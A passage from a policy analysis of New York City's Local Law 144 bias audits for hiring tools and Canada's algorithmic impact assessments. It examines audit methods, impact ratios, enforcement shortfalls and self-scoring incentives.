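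About 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. For one audit, someone generated the applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so in a large enough sample roughly half of every group will score above the median and all the ratios will be close to 1, however the real tool behaves. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. One company's dashboard showed every result for the tool in green, for "clear", based on an audit that used only test data.

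### The median and the real cut-off

For tools that produce scores, DCWP told auditors in its first draft to compare the groups' average scores. The ratio of two averages depends on the scale the vendor chooses. If two groups average 40 and 50 points, the ratio is 0.8, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio becomes 140 ÷ 150 = 0.93, although no candidate's rank has changed. In the second draft, DCWP replaced the averages with the share of each group scoring above the median. This solves the problem of scale, and the auditor doesn't need to know what score an employer requires.

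Using the median also means the audit tests only one cut-off, the one that lets half the candidates through. NYU Langone received about 29 applications for each position, and an employer with that many may well interview only a small fraction of applicants. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that a tool can look perfectly fair at the median and very unfair at other cut-offs. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits.

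In one theoretical example, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 points in group A and 15 in group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so both have an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews everyone who scores more than 65, about 16 per cent of group B gets through but only about 0.1 per cent of group A. With a cut-off of 40, group B is at a disadvantage instead, as 98 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B pass, giving group B an impact ratio of 0.77.

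Real tools may behave less dramatically. Filippi and colleagues also examined ten models trained by a recruitment company, using scores for 77,460 candidates. The company's cut-off was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Testing each model for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 cases. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule. In the other four they disagreed about at least one group, and in three of those a ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. The median therefore gave the right verdict most of the time, but this was a fairly easy test because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where one might expect the median to be.

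The researchers propose two measures that cover the whole range of scores. Let *p* be the proportion of candidates the employer rejects, IR(*p*) be a group's impact ratio at that cut-off, and π(*p*) be the weight given to each value of *p*.

- The average impact ratio is ∫₀¹ IR(*p*) π(*p*) d*p*.
- The share of cut-offs that satisfy the four-fifths rule is ∫₀¹ **1**[IR(*p*) ≥ 0.8] π(*p*) d*p*, where **1** counts 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

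If nobody knows where employers will set the cut-off, every value of *p* gets the same weight. An employer that always rejects 90 per cent of candidates can put all the weight on 0.9, so that the average equals the ratio at its actual cut-off. That ratio would be the most informative figure for an applicant, but a pooled audit usually cannot provide it because the employers in the pool may have set different cut-offs.

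## Auditors and enforcement in New York

A bias audit also depends on who carries it out and what data they can see. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners (their preprint counts 16) between July 2023 and January 2024, mostly from firms that carried out audits under Local Law 144 or prepared companies for them. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. The interviews give only one side's view of employers and vendors, and some interviewees would probably gain business from a stricter law. However, the interviewees had seen audits that never became public.

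### Who counts as independent

Groves and colleagues describe the law's independent auditor as a third-party expert with no financial stake in the tool's success or the employer's results. No body accredits these auditors. The interviewees based their authority on varied backgrounds, including social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor may give advice. Some firms only prepared companies for an audit, for example by putting their data in order. Two interviewees from such firms refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should grade a system, not help improve it. Others also advised clients on how to reduce bias, and one saw no conflict between this and the law. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, bars financial auditors from selling certain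 other services to companies they audit. Another said that working closely with clients on their data had improved the audits. Both sides may be right, since a firm that has helped organise a client's data knows the data better but also has a reason to judge the result favourably.

Some employers had their own staff do early audits, reasoning that another department counted as independent. This seems wrong, because employees are not third parties and have a stake in the company. Two interviewees thought that even an outside auditor's independence might be compromised by its fee. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine, but in the United States a public board oversees them. Groves and colleagues suggest a similar board for algorithm auditors.

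### Getting the data

The calculations in a bias audit are simple, but auditors often struggled to get the data. The vendor may hold the records of how its tool scored people, while the law binds only the employer, so the employer and the auditor have to persuade the vendor to share them. One interviewee called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with them. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some clients released very little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem.

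Many employers had no record of applicants' sex or race. Their tools could still favour men, but some of these employers argued that without the data they couldn't be biased. Interviewees said that auditors guessed sex and race from names, although DCWP forbids this. One described a client that had no figures on sex and assumed that half the applicants and half of those selected were women, because about half the US population is female. This assumption makes the impact ratio 1 regardless of whom the tool selected.

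An auditor with complete data could still manipulate the results. DCWP gives almost no guidance on how to choose a sample, and one interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors said they would never do this, and the study reports no case of it, but a reader could not detect it from the published table alone.

The interviewees credited the law with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others.

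### Why employers withhold audits

Clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private may have had sound financial reasons. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and DLA Piper notes that they can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost up to $547,500. An interviewee was unsure whether the fine applies per audit or per candidate. Charging per candidate would make the total far higher.

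In March 2024, Groves could identify only 20 published audits in New York, a city with more than 200,000 employers. That count is weak evidence about the rate of compliance, because an unknown number of those employers are exempt. In the companion report *Code & conduct* (2024), Groves infers from the small number of audits that the penalties were too low. But the maximum penalty is a large sum for most companies, and it is more likely that employers did not expect to pay it. Some auditors told Groves that their clients preferred to wait and see whether DCWP would fine anyone, and several doubted that it could enforce the law properly.

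An employer that publishes a poor result risks a discrimination lawsuit. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," said an interviewee with experience at a vendor, who called such a ratio "basically grounds for a lawsuit". Suppose an employer's audit contains a ratio of 0.7. The employer sees a 1 per cent chance that the city will fine it $547,500 for not publishing, and a 5 per cent chance that publishing will lead to a discrimination claim that costs $200,000. Its expected loss is $5,475 if it doesn't publish and $10,000 if it does. Publishing has the lower expected loss only if the employer puts the chance of the fine above about 1.8 per cent.

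These numbers are invented, and many published audits contain ratios below 0.8, so fear of lawsuits did not stop everyone. But an employer with a bad result has very little legal reason to publish it if it expects no enforcement. Legal advice may also keep some problems private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which an opponent in court generally cannot demand to see.

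### What happens to a complaint

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find violations. Applicants can complain only if they suspect that a tool assessed them, which they are supposed to learn from the employer's notice. An employer that unlawfully sends no notice is therefore less likely to draw a complaint.

If she does suspect something, she can call 311, the city's number for information and complaints. The operator has to recognise that her complaint concerns hiring software and pass it to DCWP, which has to record it and investigate. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, tested this route in an audit published in December 2025. The audit covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025.

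According to DLA Piper's summary, 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that of 12 calls, three reached DCWP, eight went to the state labour department, and in one the caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its website had no explicit instructions for making one.

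In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). RiskTemplate puts the total at two in two years. Timko and Schmidt write that many complaints remained unresolved, which is hard to reconcile with a total of two unless they include general enquiries.

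Lost calls probably explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If real callers got through as rarely as the test callers did, two complaints received would imply about eight attempts. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, and people can also complain online, but eight would still be very few for a city of New York's size. Most applicants with grounds for complaint probably never tried, because they did not know that software had assessed them or had not heard of the law. Mayuga described an "education-first" approach, with roundtables for interested groups and information sent to community organisations and business associations. The state auditors judged the outreach minimal and criticised DCWP for not examining why complaints were so rare.

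### One problem or seventeen

The state auditors also checked DCWP's reviews. The department had used work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify 32 companies that had published bias audits, and it found one problem among them. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

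DCWP had a formal Enforcement Workbook for compliance reviews and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, and DCWP has not confirmed them, so they do not show that about half of the companies broke the law. Even so, disagreement over borderline cases is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some mistakes are also easy to spot without technical expertise, such as the impossible ratios above 1 that Gerchick and colleagues found.

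All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably more compliant than average. The comparison shows how well DCWP read the available audits, but it cannot resolve null compliance, where outsiders don't know whether a missing audit breaks the law. To address that problem, the state auditors searched recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, for vendors and employers that Local Law 144 might cover. DCWP did not routinely follow up on such leads.

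### The city's reply

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources were why it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to:

- publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from start to finish;
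- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits every year;
- use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations.

The department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors identified, though it said it might look at some.

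DCWP's statement about the evidence carries little weight because the agency had received hardly any complaints, rarely looked for violations elsewhere, and missed most of the potential problems in the audits it reviewed. But the comptroller did not show that non-compliance was widespread.

The argument from resources is stronger. Mayuga testified that the council passed the law in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, that the administration gave DCWP no new resources for it, and that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination. Investigating how an employer weighs a tool's score against a recruiter's opinion could take a long time. But DCWP could have used the workbook it already had, and checking a published table for missing figures or impossible ratios takes very little work.

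The promised changes would mainly help applicants who already suspect a violation. They would do much less to deter an employer from publishing nothing and sending no notices, because DCWP would still be unlikely to investigate without a complaint.

Law firms and vendors, which sell help with compliance, nevertheless predicted a much tougher regime. DLA Piper told employers they might expect "stringent enforcement", and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, another vendor's blog post, announced more investigations and real penalties. The comptroller had only made recommendations, and DCWP was free to refuse some of them.

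### Enforcement under Sam Levine

DCWP changed considerably in 2026, but there is little sign that its enforcement of this law did. Sam Levine, who had run the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, became commissioner around the start of the year under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that Mamdani has increased the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. DCWP also has a new Research and Analytics Division. These changes make it harder for the department to cite a lack of resources than it was in 2025.

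The best-known results concern other laws. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, a case unrelated to bias audits. WilmerHale describes work on hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and prices based on customers' personal data. A bill that Levine supports would let DCWP act faster against unconscionable business practices, but it protects consumers and would not help job applicants rejected by hiring software.

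Hiring tools are at least on the department's agenda. WilmerHale includes algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools along with their pricing models and chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine gave a speech that autumn setting out an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 would fit that strategy. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

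No fine or court case under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still called the comptroller's audit the key development under the law. DCWP may have contacted some employers privately, since Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions in the first two years as rare, which implies there were some. They add that DCWP did not check afterwards whether the employers had fixed the problems.

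Before Levine took over, DCWP refused to search for violations, and it has not publicly reversed that decision. Levine could reverse it without a new law, because Local Law 144 already allows the department to investigate without a complaint.

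## How Canada scores the risk of government systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments even when software only assists an officer. Departments therefore cannot avoid it the way a New York employer can avoid a bias audit, by giving its software less weight than its recruiters. The Canadian government also knows which organisations it is regulating. There are about 97 institutions, according to its guide to the directive's scope.

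### Which decisions count

The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a permit or admitting someone to Canada. Clients include businesses, people abroad and the government's own employees. The directive applies to software that replaces or assists an officer's judgement at any point in the process. The guide's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud, summarises a file for an officer who decides on eligibility, or filters CVs for a government job. If the bank in the earlier example were a federal department, its CV-scoring software would need an assessment.

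The software need not use AI. Rules that officials write by hand also count if they draw on the officials' judgement. A program that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, does not count, and neither do spam filters or chatbots that direct people to government websites. Departments have some latitude in deciding what counts, because whether someone meets a criterion such as "financial need" is obvious in some cases and requires judgement in others.

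The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, because of the agency's founding statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly, for example by using them on a new group of clients. The directive also exempts research and laboratory tests, but it covers small trials that affect real clients.

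### Who answers the questions, and when

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment unless the head of the department names someone else. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a team with expertise in the service, the data and the system's design complete it.

The team answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the impact level can guide how it builds the system, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. The department then publishes the second set of results on the government's open data website. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

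If a department fails to do this, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, can impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The directive sets no fixed fine.

### How answers become points

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score.

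| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Many questions need only a yes or no. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny and whether the algorithm will be difficult to explain. Other questions have graded answers. The team rates the effects of the decision as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. It also rates the impact on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains its choice in writing.

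Published results show how many points each answer earned. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model that helps with a backlog of employment insurance claims. When new information about a claim arrives, the department has to recalculate the benefit, and it faces about 300,000 such recalculations a year. The model predicts whether the benefit will rise, fall or stay the same, so that the department can close the cases where it expects no change and give officers the rest. These are some of its answers, scored under an earlier version of the questionnaire whose points may differ from today's:

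| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system use personal information? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it use data from multiple sources? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | Yes | 4 |
| How much of the decision does it automate? | Part | 2 |
| Are the effects reversible? | Reversible | 1 |
| What is the impact on economic interests? | Little to none | 1 |
| Is the algorithm difficult to explain? | No | 0 |

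The system scored 30 points and was placed at level I. The section on data accounted for 18 of those points.

According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat decides how many points to give a question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. In 2018, the tool's designers called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a proposal for a workshop at an AI conference.

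Under the current weights, the decision and impact areas together are worth 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total, which is only enough for level II. A system with the worst possible answers about what it decides and how it affects people therefore needs at least 27 more points from other areas to reach level III. Adding the maximum for data would bring it to 115 points, or 68 per cent, still short of level IV. A simple, transparent system with modest data needs could do serious harm and still get a middling grade, although systems that can do such harm will usually use personal data and score points elsewhere too.

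### How safeguards lower the score

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A team earns points if, for example, it has a documented process for testing data for bias, keeps a log of changes to the model or gives clients a way to challenge a decision. These points have no effect unless the team earns at least 62 of the possible 77, or 80 per cent. The tool then deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score.

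Suppose a department builds software to assess applications for a training grant. Its risk answers earn 88 of 169 points, or 52 per cent, which puts it just inside level III. The Secretariat's description of the deduction could mean 15 per cent of the score or, less naturally, 15 percentage points. Both readings give the same level:

| Mitigation score | Deduction | Final score | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
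| 61 of 77 | None | 52% | III |
| 62 of 77 | 15% of the raw score | 88 × 0.85 = 74.8 points, or 44% | II |
| 62 of 77 | 15 percentage points | 52 − 15 = 37% | II |

One mitigation point therefore moves the system down a level. But the deduction can never lower a system by two levels. If the deduction is 15 per cent of the raw score, it moves a system from level III to level II only when the raw score is below about 59 per cent. A system at 70 per cent stays at level III however good its safeguards are.

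### What each level requires

The table shows the main duties in the 2023 text of the directive. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* still gives the same minimum numbers of reviewers.

| Duty | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | As level II, plus a published description of the system | As level III |
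| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with every refusal, plus a published general one | As level II | As level II |
| Human involvement | None needed in individual decisions | None needed in individual decisions | A person makes the final decision | As level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
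| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, would extend the notice requirement to level I and have the assistant deputy minister approve systems at levels I and II. It would still require a person to make the final decision only at levels III and IV.

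At level II, the head of the department no longer has to approve the training grant system, and the department no longer has to publish a description with the notice. Under the 2023 text, staff also no longer have to complete training courses, and the department no longer needs a plan for running the service if the system fails. The department must still notify applicants, explain each refusal and consult at least one expert. It must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system affects different groups of people.

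Most importantly for applicants, the software is now allowed to refuse them on its own. At level III, an officer would have had to make that decision.

A department can thus give up one safeguard by adopting others that serve a different purpose. An audit trail helps someone reconstruct a wrong refusal afterwards, but an officer might have prevented it. A team can also qualify for the deduction without any consultation points, because these make up only 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the remaining 67 are 87 per cent of the total.

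The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, when they are cheapest to build. But only teams that reach 62 points get it, so a team that expects to reach 50 gets no deduction for improving to 60.

### Promises and finished work

In the first assessment, teams earn many of the mitigation points for things they plan to do. In the 2025 wording of one question, for example, they answer whether the audit trail "will" capture all the system's recommendations or decisions. In the second assessment, before launch, they answer whether it does. A department that promised safeguards but did not build them should therefore lose its deduction and go back to level III.

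This is a sensible check, but it comes late. By then the department may have designed the whole service around automatic refusals and hired too few officers to review them. Its staff would then have a strong reason to describe a half-finished safeguard as complete. A few questions at both stages also concern future plans, including whether the team will regularly retrain the model or review its rules.

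### Whether departments should score themselves

The department that wants a system also answers the questions used to score it. One advantage is that its staff already know what data they use and how officers work, while an outside assessor would have to learn this for every system. The method is also quick. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the Government of Canada's web page for an earlier version with around 80 questions, gave a minimum time of 35 minutes. The current version has 106 questions and probably takes longer, but should still be a small burden for a project that may run for years.

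A published assessment includes the team's answers and usually its reasons for them, so outsiders can dispute a particular answer and work out how it affects the score. The same answers to the same version of the questionnaire always give the same level.

Two teams may still answer differently about the same system, because the impact questions do not define where "little to no impact" ends and "moderate impact" begins. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that officials had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. She was speaking about implementing the directive in general, but her remark applies well to these ratings.

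Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are also hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what appears to be the same employment insurance model, or a closely related one, shows 27 points and level II, while the assessment described above gave 30 points and level I. Neither score included a deduction, so the maximum score must have differed.

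Departments score their own systems and benefit from a low score, because a lower level means fewer duties and, below level III, no need for approval by the head of the department. A team can see which level its answers produce and try again with milder ones. The earlier version stored answers only on the user's computer, so nobody else would know about the first attempt. Repeated use also has a legitimate purpose, since it lets teams see how a design change would affect their duties. But the published result looks the same whether a team changed the design or only its description.

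The Secretariat also tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a team that has never checked whether its system creates a particular risk can score lower than one that checked and found it. Some newer questions let teams answer "unsure" and explain why, which at least records what they don't know. Giving unknown risks the highest score instead would encourage teams to check for them.

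The employment insurance assessment shows why someone else should review the answers. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It explained that the model correctly identified claims with no change in benefits 90 per cent of the time, and that in the worst case the model would wrongly classify someone owed a higher benefit as having no change. That error could matter a good deal to a person living on employment insurance. The department had safeguards, including random checks by staff and a full recalculation if the claimant enquired, but claimants who don't know they are owed money have little reason to enquire.

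Two other answers are hard to reconcile. The department received four risk points because its system interfaces with other IT systems. It also received a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system, which the question defines as one with no connections to any other system. The tool accepted both answers, though a reader would quickly notice the conflict. The mitigation point did not change the level.

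### Who checks the answers

At levels II to IV, peer reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. Under the guide to peer review, they should first compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. The guide's suggested time for a review is one to three months, far longer than it takes to fill in the questionnaire.

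The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, much as employers in New York choose and pay their auditors. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to choose outside experts, document any fee and be wary of reviewing each other's work. It also requires the department to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system is used. These precautions are reasonable, and stricter than New York's requirements for auditors.

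The bigger weakness is that the score itself determines whether an expert has to review it. An expert still has to check a team's answers if the team understates the risks of a level III system and gets level II, but not if it understates the risks of a level II system and gets level I. The employment insurance model was rated level I, so the directive did not require an expert to examine the rating or the contradictory answers behind it.

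Members of the public may also mistake the result for an outside judgement. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* says that a completed assessment "concluded that the tool has little to no impact on Canadians" and that the tool has all the necessary privacy and security safeguards. The low rating may well be right, since officers still make every decision to refuse a passport. But the government answered the questionnaire itself, and a questionnaire can record that a safeguard exists without showing that it works.

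The government could address these problems and keep self-scoring. The Secretariat could have experts check a random sample of level I assessments, which would discourage departments from understating risk without slowing down every small project. It could also use the raw impact score to determine whether a human must make the decision, and let the deduction reduce only the other duties. An officer would then still decide whether to refuse the training grant, even if the department had earned every mitigation point.

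## What Canada's published assessments and reviews showed

Canadian departments must publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, but almost none appeared there at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeated a report in the Globe and Mail newspaper that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. This was probably the assessment of an online service for access-to-information requests, because the Government of Canada's record of it still refers to the "proposed" directive.

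Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five published assessments in 2022. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* put the number at 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) put it at 22 that August. The portal shows four more from 2025 and another, Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), for a virtual assistant that helps with pay cases, dated 27 March 2026. That makes at least 27, assuming the government has withdrawn none.

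Records on the Open Government Portal, together with the employment insurance assessment, identify 19 of them by department:

| Department | Assessments | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship | 6 | Visa triage, refugee sponsorship, passports |
| Employment and Social Development | 2 | Employment insurance, inspections of employers |
| Public Services and Procurement | 2 | Pay cases |
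| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | 2 | Sorting images of child abuse, transcription |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | 2 | Access-to-information requests, staffing |
| Veterans Affairs | 2 | Mental health and disability benefits |
| Border Services Agency | 1 | Remote reporting by smartphone |
| Public Health Agency | 1 | Proof of vaccination |
| Transport Canada | 1 | Risk of air cargo |

The immigration department probably published most of the rest, since the World Privacy Forum attributes nearly half of the 22 to it.

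There appears to be no published count of the assessments by impact level. The portal's listings omit the level, so a reader has to open each file to find it. The employment insurance results were levels I and II. Three of the immigration department's records list "peer review" as a keyword, which suggests level II or higher, although a department may also commission a review that the directive does not require.

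### How many systems need an assessment

Twenty-seven assessments could reflect good or poor compliance, depending on how many systems need one. Bitar and colleagues suggested that the early count was low because the directive exempted older systems, the pandemic diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the directive. They also cited a briefing by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, which documented more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20, though many were unfinished or unrelated to decisions about clients.

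In November 2025, the President of the Treasury Board published a longer list, the government's first public AI register (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. If every system in the register needed an assessment, departments would have published about 7 per cent of those required. But the register includes early projects and internal tools that may fall outside the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which systems should have had an assessment, which is Canada's version of null compliance.

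The register could fairly easily show readers which assessments are missing by giving a reason for each exemption. The fields that Das, Tessono and colleagues list include each system's users, status, data sources and vendor, but not its impact level or a link to an assessment. New York could also require employers to give a reason for each exemption.

The researchers were more interested in how the register describes AI. They counted the entries in each category and coded the descriptions for information about the algorithm, the organisation's procedures and the staff's discretion. They found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries included little about the judgement and training staff need to use the systems or how uncertain the results are. In their view, a reader learns that a system exists but not how to challenge what it does.

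This study examines only the register's text, so it cannot show how officials use the software. Some of the gaps may come from how the government compiled the register. The OECD describes it as an early version assembled from existing material, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The 86 per cent figure may also understate how many systems affect the public. If it reflects who operates the software, a tool that officers use to process visa applications would count as internal.

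### Missing and late assessments

The Globe and Mail also reported that the Department of National Defence had failed to complete an assessment. The case seems to have involved software for recruiting executives. If so, the department may not have broken the directive, because the directive then covered only services to clients outside the government, and officials classed recruitment as an internal service.

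Bitar and colleagues found that other departments had published some assessments only after the systems were in use. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the only assessment of ArriveCAN, the pandemic app for travellers entering Canada, came a year and a half after launch. The published assessment concerns the app's recognition of proof of vaccination, so it may have been less late for that feature than for the app as a whole.

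The government can respond to a breach of the directive with anything from extra training to financial penalties for the officials responsible, but by the third review it had disciplined nobody. The immigration department told Parliament in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) that nobody had ever found it in breach and that it had a perfect score for compliance in an internal government rating. That is a good record on the directive's formal duties, but it does not show whether the answers in the department's assessments were accurate.

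### The third review

The directive originally required a review every six months. The first review led to amendments that mostly clarified existing duties, and the second led to guidelines. The third is the best documented, because Bitar and colleagues, who worked on data and AI policy at the Secretariat, published each problem they found with a recommendation and draft wording. The changes that followed took effect on 25 April 2023 (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023).

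The directive did not protect the government's own staff and job applicants, although departments had begun to use software in hiring. Bitar and colleagues described a campaign to recruit executives in which automated systems shortlisted candidates using behavioural assessments. They also cited New York City's hiring law, which was not yet in force and so had no results to learn from. They proposed that the directive apply to "external or internal services", and the government extended it to hiring, performance management and security screening.

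The old text required departments to publish an assessment but set no deadline. The Secretariat had encouraged them to publish before launch, but some had not. Bitar and colleagues recommended making this mandatory. The amended clause requires departments to complete the assessment and release the results before a system goes into production.

Until 2023, departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews, and the directive didn't say whether the review had to come before launch. This made the reviews much less useful, because clients had only the department's own description of its system. Departments might be unable to publish a review in full if the reviewers had signed non-disclosure agreements or the material was classified, so the team proposed a plain-language summary as a minimum. Departments must now publish the findings, in full or as a summary, before launch.

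The six-month interval between reviews of the directive was far too short. The first review's amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the government's use of AI had changed considerably. The team was almost always working on a review, sometimes two at once, which left less time to tell departments about the directive and help them follow it. The interval is now two years, and the government's chief information officer can request an extra review if something urgent comes up.

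The team found four further problems, and the amendments addressed all of them:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Departments had to test data for bias, but not the model | Test both before launch |
| The directive required a "meaningful explanation" without defining it | Describe the system's role, data, criteria and output |
| No specific rules covered the data that systems generate | Make these data traceable, protect them and delete them when appropriate |
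| Departments did not have to justify automation | Ask what need the system meets and whether they considered manual alternatives |

The criteria for explanations resemble those in a French law of 2016, which the team quoted as a model.

This is strong evidence that a scheme's own experience changed its rules, because the findings came before the decision and the draft wording relates to specific clauses. However, two of the amendments, the measures to make system design more inclusive and the questions about effects on people with disabilities, match nothing in the team's recommendations. They may have come from the consultation that followed.

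The findings were based mostly on questions from departments, press reports and the few published assessments. This evidence was enough to show that a clause was unclear or lacked a deadline, but not whether explanations helped clients understand a refusal. The officials who reviewed the directive also ran it.

The wider scope has had some visible effect. In February 2024 the Secretariat published an assessment of a staffing pilot on the Open Government Portal, and assessments of two staff pay tools have followed. At least five assessments appeared between 8 January and 25 April 2024, as many as in the directive's first three years. The 25 April deadline for existing systems to meet the new requirements may have prompted some of them. The portal does not give the systems' launch dates, so these records cannot show whether departments now publish on time.

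### The fourth review

By 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was more concerned with whether departments followed the directive at all. The first group of proposals in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. The assistant deputy minister responsible for a system would have to approve the assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries.

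Other proposals would:

- bring in seven offices that report to Parliament, including those of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner;
- make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems;
- ban some uses, such as inferring emotions to judge someone's skills or taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime;
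- ask whether any of the data could stand in for a protected characteristic, such as race, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

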